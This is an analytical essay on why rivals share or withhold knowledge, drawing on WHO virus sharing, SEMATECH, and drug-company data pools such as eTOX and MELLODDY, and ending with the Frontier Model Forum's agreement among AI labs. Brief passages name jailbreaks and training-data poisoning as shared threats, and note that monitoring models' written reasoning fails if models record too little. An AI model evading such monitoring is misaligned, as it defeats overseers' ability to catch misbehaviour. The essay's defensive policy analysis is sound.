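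The WHO's members negotiated for four years and adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries still send samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses to the network without charge, and laboratories within the network should not seek patents on them. But a company outside the network now has to sign a contract to get them. A vaccine maker must accept at least two commitments from a list of six. It can, for example:

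- donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it comes off the production line;
- reserve at least 10 percent for the WHO at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

Companies that use the network also pay it $28 million a year between them, about half of what it cost to run in 2010.

A country that supplies samples therefore gets a claim on the product, and the company knows in advance what it will owe. The claim is modest, since poorer countries have most of the world's people and the donations start at a tenth of the vaccine. It is also largely untested, because companies owe the vaccine only in a flu pandemic, and the last one was in 2009. Still, after years of appeals to solidarity had failed, the framework restored sharing by offering something in return to the side that had stopped.

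The framework was seven months old when the H5N1 dispute broke out. In a statement of 30 December 2011, collected by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012), the WHO warned that the new H5N1 research could undermine it. Countries had just agreed to share viruses in exchange for benefits, including the results of research on those viruses. If the United States decided which foreigners could read the full papers, a country like Indonesia might reasonably have asked why it should keep sending samples. Sandman thought the Geneva meeting favoured full publication partly to protect this fragile agreement, and the American board's majority gave a similar reason for its vote. A restriction meant to prevent misuse would have reduced r for the countries supplying the samples.

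### The missing annex

The 2011 framework has two large gaps. It covers only flu, and its contracts apply to physical samples, not to the genetic sequences that laboratories read from them. Anyone can download a sequence from an open database without signing anything. In January 2020 Chinese scientists posted the sequence of the new coronavirus online, and companies began designing vaccines within days, before most of them had a sample.

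The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, is supposed to close both gaps. Its system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing would cover other pathogens and their sequences. Participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 percent of their vaccines, medicines and tests in a pandemic, at least half of it donated. But governments left the working rules for an annex, and the agreement can't open for signature until they finish it.

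WHO member states had hoped to finalize the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex by May 2026 but now aim for May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a friendly September round that reached no consensus. Delegates were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases would take part, what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, and whether to exclude flu, which already has its own rules. The article comes from the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, but its account of slow progress fits the WHO's timetable. In November, France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned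 French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

Databases are a particularly hard problem because open downloads speed up research but leave the countries that supply the sequences with little to bargain with. Requiring users to register and accept terms before they download a sequence makes it harder for companies to avoid paying, but scientists lose time in an outbreak and some may go elsewhere.

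### Danger and rivalry need different remedies

The sharer's sum can cover both disputes if it includes the harm from misuse. A lab or a country then gains by sharing if

d × H + r > c + m

where c is still the value of the lead it gives up, and m is the harm it expects to suffer if somebody misuses the finding.

When m is the problem, a lab can still share its findings with responsible rivals in confidence. The H5N1 dispute suggests setting up a confidential channel beforehand, because a journal editor with a finished paper can't wait for a government to create one. This is easier for AI labs than it was for the flu researchers, because a warning about a way around models' safeguards may need to reach only a handful of companies, which makes a leak much less likely.

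When a party withholds something because others would profit from it, it needs something in return for sharing. Indonesia resumed sharing virus samples only when the terms gave it something back. The comparison with rival companies is imperfect, since Indonesia supplied the drug makers and did not compete with them. But a lab with a profitable training recipe has a similar complaint, that others would earn money from what it gave away. A secure channel would not solve this, but a contract that gives the lab a payment or a rival's recipe might.

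Virologists compete for credit more than for sales, so their record somewhat overstates how well AI labs would cooperate. A redacted paper in *Science* still has its authors' names on it, and Fouchier's university said that the team would follow the board's advice despite its reservations. A scientist loses little in a joint pause if the other leading teams stop as well. Delay can let someone else publish first, but that risk ends with publication, and the scientists then have every reason to explain what they did. A company may have reason to keep a method secret for as long as it earns money. Redaction failed in 2012 even though the scientists had agreed to it and had almost nothing to sell.

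## Semiconductor firms in SEMATECH

The American chip makers that founded SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") in 1987 competed for sales, whereas virologists mostly compete for credit. The founders meant to work out together how to make better chips, but they soon learned that they would share only some of that knowledge.

### Why rivals joined

Computer sales slowed worldwide between 1984 and 1986, just as many new chip factories, especially in Japan, were starting production. The price of computer memory fell by 70 percent in a year, and most American firms stopped making DRAM, the most common type of memory chip. *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation* (Webre 1990), a study for the US Congress, gives two explanations, which could both be true. Japanese companies may have used their profits from televisions and video recorders to undercut the Americans,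 or the Americans may have found other chips more profitable.

The American chip industry wanted to regain market share. The Defense Department was worried about depending on foreign chips, although only 3 percent of the computer chips in its own survey were imported. Fourteen firms that together made about 80 percent of American chips joined SEMATECH. Its budget was about $200 million a year, half from the members and half from the Defense Department. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

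Rivals who do research together risk being sued for restricting competition, and in the United States a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 removed triple damages for research ventures that registered with the Justice Department. American firms formed 575 such ventures from 1985 to 1994, according to *Collaborative R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology. The law made cooperation less risky, but firms still needed a reason to cooperate. When Congress extended it to joint production in 1993, the early filings included only three production ventures.

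### The recipes stayed at home

SEMATECH planned to build an advanced factory in Austin, Texas, and teach its members how to run one. According to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989), its first goal was to produce two kinds of memory chip at factory scale, with features 0.8 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). The factory was ready in 32 weeks. Member firms lent SEMATECH more than half of its technical staff, for six months to two and a half years.

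Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps, such as coating, patterning and etching a thin silicon disc called a wafer. Chip makers buy most of their machines from suppliers, but each chip maker has its own process, which covers the order of the steps, the machine settings and the tricks that reduce defects. Engineers often learn these by experiment without fully understanding why they work, a lot like an AI lab's recipe for training on human feedback.

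SEMATECH's members were reluctant to show one another their processes. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) gives this as the main reason SEMATECH changed course in its second year and began working mostly with equipment and materials suppliers. *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) also reports that the original aim of developing next-generation manufacturing technology had proved hard to achieve, and that SEMATECH had turned to generic technology and the equipment industry. Contracts with suppliers rose from about 20 percent of the budget in 1988 to more than 60 percent in 1991.

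Secrecy wasn't the only reason. Webre points out that the members' processes differed so much that many could not have used one another's. IBM's chips had 0.8-micron features, while Rockwell's had 1.8-micron features. Robert Noyce, who ran SEMATECH, said the suppliers were in much worse shape than anyone had expected. The government also pressed for more contracts with suppliers.

But the members used largely the same machines. Suppose ten of them own an etching machine that keeps breaking down, and finding the fault costs $5 million. They would spend $50 million in total if each investigated alone, but only $500,000 each if they investigated together, and all ten would get a better machine. No firm would have to reveal what it etches or which settings it uses, and none would fall behind another member. In the sharer's sum, c is almost zero and r includes the $4.5 million that each firm saves.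 A firm that paid for the repair alone wouldn't get much of a lead, because the supplier would want to sell the improved machine to everyone.

The suppliers now worried that engineers from rival equipment makers would see their designs in Austin, so SEMATECH moved most of the projects to the suppliers' sites and generally let them own the results. When it developed a new machine jointly with a supplier, it paid no more than a third of the cost. It also arranged to buy 16 machines from GCA, a struggling American maker of equipment that projects circuit patterns onto wafers, and to give them to members to test.

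The members still wanted an advantage over firms outside the group. At first, a supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could license SEMATECH's knowledge for the first two years. Suppliers and outsiders objected strongly to the sales ban, and SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991. Members could still get new machines six to nine months before anyone else, about as long as Google DeepMind's embargo on "strategic" papers.

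### What happened to research spending

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) tested two hypotheses about how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending. Under the commitment hypothesis, SEMATECH gets firms to pay for research they would otherwise leave to others because much of the benefit goes to competitors. Total spending should rise, by at most the dues of 1 percent of sales. Under the sharing hypothesis, firms stop paying separately for the same work, so total spending should fall.

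They used the accounts of 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's fourteen founders. They compared members' research spending, as a share of sales, with that of non-members, after allowing for each firm's usual level, its spending the year before, its age and the ups and downs of the industry. Membership lowered the share by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points, depending on the method. They then took 1.4 points as a rough middle figure and worked out what it meant for 1991:

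| Firms in the sample | Sales | Actual research spending | Estimate without SEMATECH | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH members | $20.7 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.5 billion | about 12% |
| All firms | $31.1 billion | $3.2 billion | $3.5 billion | about 9% |

The estimated saving was $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the whole industry's research spending and a larger share of the members' own. This saving is relative to what members would otherwise have spent. Their average research spending rose after 1988, from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales, but non-members' spending rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

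Irwin and Klenow also give a formula for how useful the joint research was to a member:

effective research = own research + 2 × θ × all members' dues

Here θ is the value to a member firm of a dollar spent by SEMATECH, relative to a dollar spent on the firm's own research. If fourteen identical firms each pay dues of 1 percent of sales and the government matches them, SEMATECH can spend 28 percent of one firm's sales. Each firm can then cut its own research by 28 × θ percent of sales and still know as much as before. After dues, it saves 28 × θ − 1 percent of sales. For that saving to be 1.4 percent, θ has to be about 0.09.

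A dollar of SEMATECH's research therefore replaced only about nine cents of research at each member. But fourteen members benefited and the government matched their dues, so each dollar of dues replaced about $2.40 of the members' own spending. Without the government's match, it would have replaced about $1.20, so the dues would still have been worth paying, but only by a small margin.

### How far to trust the estimate

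Flamm and Wang reanalyzed the same data in *SEMATECH Revisited* and found serious problems. Of the 71 firms, 12 had no direct part in making chips and another ten designed chips but did not manufacture them. The published tables had swapped two sets of results. One estimate, a fall of 1.04 percentage points, was only 0.01 when they reran the numbers. A version that gave more weight to large firms held up, at about 1.5 points, and stayed close to that when they kept only the firms that made integrated circuits. But the results became unstable when they added more firms and five more years. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

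They also doubted that a fall in spending can distinguish between the two hypotheses. Sharing can also raise spending. Suppose two firms each need to do $60 million of preparatory research before starting their own $50 million project, which would earn $100 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither starts. If they split the preparatory research, each spends $80 million and makes a $20 million profit, and their combined research spending rises from zero to $160 million.

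By 1991 most of SEMATECH's money went to suppliers, so any saving probably came from paying for tests and improvements once, and very little from members revealing their processes. Webre doubted that joint research avoids much duplication, because firms often have to repeat research before they can use it, and rivals who seem to be doing the same work may be trying different approaches to the same goal. The second reason is especially relevant to AI safety, where a lab that repeats a rival's experiment may find a mistake in it.

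Most SEMATECH members kept paying into it, which is the best evidence that it was useful to them. Flamm and Wang note that members contributed more after the subsidy ended than they had before.

### Who left and who stayed

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that it had strayed from developing processes for advanced chips and was handing out cash to equipment companies. That shift had made cooperation easier for most members, but it took away what these three had joined for. The loss presumably mattered a lot to Micron, since it was one of the few American firms still making DRAM and the original plan had included a process for making it.

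The dues also favoured large firms. A company with chip sales of $50 million would have paid the $1 million minimum, or 2 percent of its sales, while one with sales of $3 billion would have paid 0.5 percent. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year. Intel spent about $17 million a year on SEMATECH and believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production.

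Federal funding ended in 1996, after the government had contributed roughly $850 million. The American industry had recovered by then, but Irwin and Klenow caution against crediting SEMATECH, because a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and the growing importance of microprocessors had all helped.

With the subsidy ending, SEMATECH needed new members to help pay for its work. It had turned away the American arm of a Japanese company in 1988, but it later let in firms from Europe, South Korea and Taiwan, first for a single project and from 1998 through a subsidiary called International SEMATECH. Some people in Washington objected that foreigners would benefit from research American taxpayers had funded, so foreign members needed written permission to use unpublished data from the subsidised years. No Japanese chip maker joined. Ten had already set up their own consortium, Selete.

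### Agreeing on the next machine

The first international project prepared the industry to move from 200-millimetre wafers to 300-millimetre ones, which hold more than twice as many chips. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size by paying suppliers to develop the new machines. People at both companies told Ham and colleagues that being first had cost more than it was worth, and a former IBM engineer called the experience a "fiasco". Developing the machines for 300-millimetre wafers would probably cost more than $10 billion, about ten times as much as before. No company wanted to lead this change, so none gave up an advantage by sharing the work.

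The firms agreed on standards before the suppliers built the machines. The two consortia accepted only two systems for carrying the new wafers around a factory, down from ten for the old ones. They also agreed on a timetable, but chip sales slumped in 1997 and engineers found ways to get more out of the old wafers, so nobody needed the new machines yet. Suppliers who had kept to the schedule, at a cost of $25 million or more per machine, were worse off than those who had ignored it. The American-based project had left nearly all of this risk with the suppliers.

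Firms that follow a shared plan can all make the same mistake at once. AI labs would run a similar risk if they all relied on reading models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour and later models wrote down too little of it.

SEMATECH moved to Albany in 2007 after New York State offered it money. It declined for years, and a state university absorbed it in 2015, nearly two decades after its federal subsidy ended.

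### Joint research now

Rival companies still do chip research together at imec, a nonprofit centre in Leuven, Belgium, that opened in 1984. Companies pay to join a programme and send engineers to work in imec's laboratories. Partners can use the programme's shared results, but a company can also pay for a separate project and keep the results for itself. imec doesn't sell chips, so it has no reason to favour one chip maker over another.

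This arrangement lets a company decide what to keep private before the research begins, when there is no valuable result to argue over yet. SEMATECH's members had to work out a similar division after they had built the factory. The arrangement's weakness is that a company can put its most promising questions into private projects and leave the rest to the shared programme. An AI lab could do the same with a safety method it expected to improve its products.

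The United States recently tried to set up a new shared centre, the National Semiconductor Technology Center. In 2023 the government announced plans for an independent nonprofit to run it, and the Department of Commerce later awarded the nonprofit, Natcast, up to $6.3 billion. But in August 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he was "clawing back" $7.4 billion from Natcast (Zhang, 2025, *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*). In its *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025), the department called Natcast an "unaccountable, outside entity" and objected that officials had not set up the centre within the department. A federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over.

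By November 2025 the department was taking what Zhang describes as a "venture-capital approach" to the centre's money. In October 2026, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026) announced plans to give four companies up to $389 million for research. Awards to individual companies may produce good technology, but they don't by themselves get rivals to share anything. The government ended the Natcast arrangement, so Natcast's fate is little evidence of whether chip makers were willing to cooperate. It does show how vulnerable a neutral body is when one funder can withdraw billions of dollars. SEMATECH's members had paid half its costs from the start, which made it easier for them to carry on alone.

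### Sharing to catch up

SEMATECH's members shared research to become more capable, whereas AI labs would need to share safety research even when they gained no capability from it. A better etching machine saved each chip maker money whether or not its rivals had one. A safety test may save a lab no money, and its main benefit may be a lower chance of an accident elsewhere. In the sharer's calculation, r alone made sharing worthwhile for the chip makers, even without counting d × H.

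The closest equivalent to the shared machines would be tools that every lab needs and none sells, such as software for testing models or hardware that verifies what a computer is running. Labs could pay outside suppliers to improve these tools without revealing how they train their models. Their training methods are more like the manufacturing processes, which SEMATECH's members kept private even though the government paid half the consortium's costs.

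The chip makers also had a common rival in Japan, which gave them a reason to help one another and to keep Japanese firms out. American AI labs may see Chinese labs the same way, which could make them more willing to share research with one another, including research that makes their models stronger. But an accident at a Chinese AI lab could harm people everywhere, whereas American chip makers lost nothing when a Japanese factory made bad chips. A safety group that excluded foreign rivals would therefore leave out part of the risk.

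## Drug companies that pool data

Drug companies guard their molecules at least as closely as chip makers guard their processes, because a competitor that learns of a promising structure before it is patented can start work on a similar one. They have still pooled data in several large projects. In one they published everything, in another they shared results but held back the structures, and in a third they trained a model together without showing one another any data.

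### Paying to keep markers public

People's DNA differs by a single letter at about one position in every thousand. Geneticists call these differences single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs, and use them as markers to find genes that affect a disease or a patient's response to a drug. By the late 1990s the large drug companies expected to need a lot of them.

The companies had already seen start-ups try to patent this kind of input. In the early 1990s Incyte and Human Genome Sciences filed for patents on tens of thousands of short DNA sequences that identify genes. The drug company SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for exclusive access to Human Genome Sciences' collection. Merck instead gave academic researchers an initial $10 million to find such sequences and publish them before anyone could own them. In 1997 Abbott Laboratories announced it would invest up to $45 million in Genset,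 a French company that would build private SNP databases and patent the valuable markers. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) describes how an adviser from Merck then helped persuade an American government council to back a public collection.

The SNP Consortium began work in April 1999. According to Russo, in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, attracted ten rival drug companies by offering $14 million of the estimated $45 million cost. That left about $3 million per company on average, far less than SmithKline Beecham had paid for its exclusive deal. The target, according to a July memo (NIH, 1999), was 300,000 SNPs in two years, with at least 150,000 mapped to a position in the genome. *Openness as infrastructure* reports that the consortium had released 1.4 million by the end of 2001 and eventually released 1.8 million,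 for a little over $50 million. The publicly funded Human Genome Project helped, so the consortium's own money did not pay for all of this.

Publishing a marker makes it hard for anyone else to patent it later. The consortium also filed provisional patent applications, which NHGRI, the US government's genome institute, said were only to establish dates of discovery. US law then gave priority to the first inventor, so a dated application could help defeat a rival's claim. The consortium then chose not to obtain any patents.

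Members got the map at the same time as everyone else, so a company could have saved $3 million by staying out. But if too many had stayed out, all the companies might have had to negotiate with whoever owned the markers. In the sharer's sum, c was close to zero because these companies sold drugs, not markers, and r included the licence fees and lawsuits they avoided. *Genomics in the public domain* reports that they also hoped regulators would more readily approve genetic tests based on public markers, which other scientists could check.

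Sturdy thinks the companies acted mainly to protect their own position against biotech firms. That seems right, and self-interest probably made the arrangement more reliable than goodwill would have. Nobody could take back a published marker, so the consortium did not need to check whether members kept their promises. By 2005 even the most confident commercial competitors had accepted that they might as well publish their own SNPs.

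The companies shared the markers but not what each made from them. Progress Educational Trust's *Consortium to map SNPs for clinical application* notes that members hoped to use the free map to make discoveries they could patent, such as new drugs.

### Toxicology reports without the molecule

Before a company gives a new drug to people, it has to test the drug on animals. It usually files the results away, and if the drug fails, hardly anyone outside the company sees them. In 2010 the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry, began eTOX, a project to combine these archives. Thirteen companies took part, along with universities and small software firms, and funding came to €18.7 million over seven years.

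Drug companies pooling data is the closest parallel to rival AI labs sharing safety research, because the companies competed directly and the data were about harm. They hoped to use one another's results to spot dangerous molecules earlier, which would save money and reduce animal testing.

Chemical structures were difficult to share because they could help competitors. Suppose a company stops work on an Alzheimer's drug because it damages rats' livers. A competitor that sees the drug's structure learns what kind of molecule the company thought would work, and may be able to change the part that causes the damage. Briggs, Barber and colleagues (2014), in *Value of shared preclinical safety studies*, explain that a company may still be interested in related compounds after one has failed, so it wants to keep the chemistry from competitors. But without the structure, a toxicologist learns that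 some molecule damaged rats' livers but not which molecules to avoid.

The companies dealt with this by sorting their data into tiers and appointing an honest broker. They chose Lhasa Limited, a British charity that already had a record of looking after confidential chemical data. Cases, Briggs and colleagues (2014), in *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*, describe four tiers:

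| Tier | Who could see the toxicity results | Who could see the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, on request | Anyone, on request |
| Non-confidential | All project members | All project members |
| Confidential | All project members | The owner, Lhasa, and model builders who signed a secrecy agreement |
| Private | The owner | The owner |

Each company decided which tier its data belonged in. The company or a paid contractor then extracted the results from its reports, which were mostly on paper or in scanned files. The company sent Lhasa confidential and non-confidential information in separate files, and Lhasa kept the confidential material in a separate database. A company could also test the project's models on its private data without showing the data to anyone.

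In August 2014 the database covered 1,403 substances, and the companies had classed 515 of them, or 37 percent, as confidential. By the end of 2016 it held 8,047 studies from more than 7,000 reports, according to the eTOX Consortium's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017). *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021) gives a slightly later total of 8,196 studies on 1,947 compounds.

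The honest broker made it safe for companies to hand over data, but their legal reviews still caused delays. Three years into the project, only half of the companies had contributed their first reports. Some required approval for every report, even when they had already shared the compound's structure. The eTOX Consortium concluded that companies in a future project should agree at the start on how much of their data each would make non-confidential.

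### What the pool was good for

The project was supposed to produce models that predict toxicity from a molecule's structure. By late 2014 it had 74 models, but the researchers had built all of them from public data. The companies hadn't designed their animal studies for this purpose. One study might give rats a high dose for two weeks and another might give dogs a low dose for a year, so a model builder couldn't simply label one compound toxic and the other safe. Companies also used different words for the same damage, and curators had to match more than eight million entries to standard terms.

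The public summary of the final report describes a large collection of models but gives no figures for their accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether the pooled reports led to better predictions than the public data would have.

There is better evidence that the database was useful for looking things up. A toxicologist could, for example, search for molecules that contained a particular chemical group and had damaged the liver, then read the details of each study. Briggs and colleagues reported that several companies already used the database to compare new candidates with compounds that others had tested. A company doesn't need an accurate model for this, but it does need the structures, so the 37 percent were a real loss.

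The successor project, eTRANSAFE, added results from patients to find out when harm in animals predicts harm in people. It combined public records of side effects with companies' own safety reports, and it matched the terms animal toxicologists use with those doctors use. Data came in faster than for eTOX, but halfway through the project, the companies had marked 91 percent of it as hidden from other members.

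Pognan and colleagues describe a compromise called "partial sharing", which the members were then exploring. A company would release the whole animal study except for anything that identified the compound, including its structure, biological target, the disease it was meant to treat and the company's name. Another company that found a rare side effect in the data could ask the owner for more details in confidence. The owner could also reveal the compound later, when it was less sensitive, without preparing the data again.

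Companies did not object to sharing results from control animals, which receive no drug, so their results reveal nothing about a company's drugs. Researchers began collecting these results from four-week rat studies at five companies. They hoped the records could eventually replace some of the live control animals in new studies, though regulators would have to agree to this for any study submitted to them.

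eTRANSAFE had shared over 10,000 studies by the time it ended, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* (2025). Companies in both projects limited their sharing in roughly the same way. They were willing to describe the harm, but often not the molecule that caused it, and some also withheld unusual findings that could reveal how a drug worked.

### Old projects and failures

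A sceptic could say that companies gave these projects only data they no longer needed. Both projects relied on "legacy" reports from finished studies, and many of the compounds had failed. On this view, the sharing is no evidence of how the companies would treat valuable data.

But failures are the data a safety model needs. Suppose that molecules with a certain chemical ring tend to damage the liver, and that companies have dropped all twenty they tested. A model trained on approved drugs would have no examples with the ring. Each company may have tested only one or two of the molecules, too few to notice a pattern, so they would have to combine their failures to find it. Briggs and colleagues make a similar case for the eTOX data, which they consider the best available basis for predicting the toxicity of future drugs. Of 1,200 compounds with tissue results, 732 had caused some change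 that the original report attributed to the compound, so a model could learn from plenty of harmful and harmless examples.

The failed compounds still had value to their owners, who would otherwise have had little reason to hide so many of the structures. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, an October 2026 review, reports that companies are often unwilling to share even failed compounds.

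The sceptic has a stronger point about new kinds of drugs. eTOX covered only small molecules and left out biologics such as antibodies, so a company developing an antibody would have learned little from it. An archive of old AI failures might likewise be of little help with a model built in a new way.

### Ten companies, one model

*Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* describes merging companies' private data sets as infeasible because of confidentiality and intellectual property. eTOX had merged some, but only by leaving out much of the chemistry. In June 2019 ten drug companies began a project called MELLODDY to see whether they could learn from one another's chemistry without revealing it.

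The project used data from the early stages of drug discovery, when chemists test how many different molecules affect proteins and cells. Drug companies treat these results as trade secrets, since patents don't yet cover most of them. The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports more than 2.6 billion data points on over 21 million molecules and 40,000 kinds of test.

In federated learning, each participant trains a shared model on its own data and sends out only the changes that the training makes to the model. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, describe how this worked in MELLODDY:

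1. Each company put its data into a common format, removed the names of tests and targets, and stored the data in its own cloud account.
2. Each started with a neural network that had two parts. The trunk, the same for everyone, turned a description of a molecule into a set of numbers. The head, private to each company, used those numbers to predict the company's own test results.
3. Each company ran a batch of its molecules through the network, compared the predictions with the real results, and calculated how to adjust the network to reduce the errors.
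4. It adjusted its head privately, but disguised the adjustments to the trunk and sent them to a central server.
5. The server added up the adjustments from all ten companies and sent back the total, which every company used to update its trunk.
6. They repeated this until the model stopped improving, typically after about 20 passes through the data.

The training tried to minimise a combined error:

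total error = w₁ × L₁ + w₂ × L₂ + … + w₁₀ × L₁₀

where L₁ is the model's error on the first company's data and w₁ is the weight it gets. By default, every data point counted equally, so companies with more data had more influence on the trunk.

The disguise in step 4 was essential because someone who saw a single company's adjustments could tell, with more than 90 percent accuracy, whether that company had used a particular molecule. Suppose company A wants to raise one number in the trunk by 3 and company B wants to raise it by 5. They secretly agree on a random number, say 40. A adds it and sends 43, while B subtracts it and sends −35. The server adds these to get the correct total, 8, but can't recover either company's adjustment. In MELLODDY the companies added a further secret number, which hid the total from the server too.

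A company might still work out from the trunk that one of the others had used a particular molecule, though not which company. If a member left and the traces of a molecule disappeared, the rest could guess whose it was. To prevent this, Oldenhof and colleagues suggested a contract that would let companies join or leave only in groups.

### Small gains at a modest price

All ten companies got better models than they had trained alone. The federated models were typically 4 percent better at sorting active molecules from inactive ones and 2 percent better at estimating the strength of an effect. These percentages measure how much of the distance to a perfect model the companies covered:

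improvement = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a September 2026 review, calls the gains modest. It reports starting scores of 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 for sorting molecules. A company that began at 0.70 had 0.30 left to gain, and 4 percent of that would have raised its score to about 0.71. For estimating the strength of an effect, a company that began at 0.35 would have reached about 0.36.

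The models also gave confident predictions for a wider range of molecules. Published figures for this improvement vary from 5.5 to 12 percent, perhaps because people calculated it differently. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a former student of the project's leader, argues that even a 5.5 percent improvement lets a company sort 55,000 molecules in a million with more confidence. The writer concedes that the model predicts most of these will do nothing.

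The improvements were much larger for tests of safety and of how the body handles a drug. A likely reason is that every company uses these tests to check for similar problems, such as effects on the heart, whatever disease it is trying to treat. Pooling helped most with the tests that are most like AI safety research.

MELLODDY cost €18.4 million over three years, of which the European Union paid up to €8 million, according to *MELLODDY*, a copy of the official project record on the site Opendata, web and dolomites. Computing in the third year cost $1.19 million, or about $119,000 per company. Developing a new drug costs billions of euros, and about 90 percent of the candidates that reach clinical trials fail. Avoiding a single failed €100 million trial through better predictions would have saved the ten companies more than five times the project's cost.

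But a score that rises from 0.70 to 0.71 may not prevent a failed trial, and none of these accounts links the project to a better drug or an avoided failure. MELLODDY was worth funding as an experiment because it showed that rivals could train a model together while keeping their data secret, but the measured gains alone don't show that it would be worth running every year.

The benefits were also uneven, with companies that had little data gaining more. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, said, "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." For a large company, r was therefore small, and c included the help it gave to smaller rivals.

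Paying companies according to what they contributed could fix this, but the method that disguised their data also hid how much each one had contributed. The standard way to divide the credit, the Shapley value, averages how much a member adds to every possible group of the others. Ten companies can form 1,023 groups, and an exact answer would require training a model for each.

### The federated projects that followed

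Eli Lilly avoids part of this problem by trading directly with each partner. On its TuneLab platform, launched in 2025, other companies can use some of Lilly's prediction tools if they let Lilly train the tools on their data by federated learning. Lilly interviews applicants about the quality of their science and had accepted only about 50 of more than 600 by April 2026. A small company gets tools it could not have built, while Lilly improves them without giving away its own data.

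Five companies are running a pilot called FAITE, which uses federated learning for biologics, the drugs that eTOX left out. Another group, the AI Structural Biology Network, plans to train OpenFold3, a public model that predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together. The network's members will keep their data private, but anyone will be able to use the improved model, including competitors that contributed nothing. Amsen reports no measured gains for these projects, so it is too early to say whether they do better than MELLODDY.

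Some companies are returning to the SNP Consortium's approach. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, suggested to Amsen that producing new data together and publishing them might be better than doing more complex federated learning. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, a project led by Pfizer and the research group Structural Genomics Consortium, which is measuring how proteins interact with billions of small molecules and will publish the results. Companies' existing data cover too narrow a range of molecules, and new data don't need approval from thirteen companies' lawyers if everyone agreed from the start to publish them.

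### What made toxicology shareable

Drug companies could pool toxicology data because regulators required all of them to produce it and none of them sold it. Each company had to run animal studies before it could test a drug on people, so each had an archive to offer. Most of the studies followed international guidelines, and from December 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration required companies to submit the data for new drugs in a standard format. A company could share its results without revealing how to make a drug if it could remove the chemical structure.

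Toxicology still had some competitive value, since a company that understands it well wastes less money on drugs that will fail. But buyers pay for a drug's benefits, and they expect every drug on the market to have passed its safety tests. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models could be similar if every lab had to run them under common rules. A training method that makes a model both safer and more useful is harder to share this way, because a lab would need to remove the method itself.

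## What AI labs exchange by agreement

The main agreement between frontier labs lets those that signed it tell one another how people attack their models and what dangerous things the models can do, but it doesn't cover how the labs train those models. Similarly, drug companies in the eTOX project described the harm a molecule did but often kept its structure secret.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

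The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, announced the agreement on 28 March 2025. Before that, it had spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers working out what they could share. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information, which only members receive:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to plant harmful examples in a model's training data;
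- threats, meaning people who try to break into or manipulate a model, and the methods they use;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to operate autonomously.

The list does not include alignment methods, so a lab that wanted to share a better way of training honest models would have to find another channel. The agreement is voluntary, so members can also withhold what is on the list, such as jailbreaks.

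In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum warned there that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will bring penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It therefore limits what a recipient may do with the information. For example, a member may use a rival's report of a jailbreak to train its own model to resist the same attack, but not to improve its products in general.

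This limit matters most for capabilities of concern, because a warning about a new ability can lead rivals to pursue it, as in Ding's model. A rule against commercial use of the information lowers c, what the sharer loses by sharing, only to the extent that the sharer trusts the others to follow it. Rivals can't unlearn that an ability is possible, and a lab can't easily tell whether that knowledge is why a rival changed its plans.

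Members may use a reported flaw for "safety research", among other purposes, but this permission does not extend the agreement to sharing alignment training methods.

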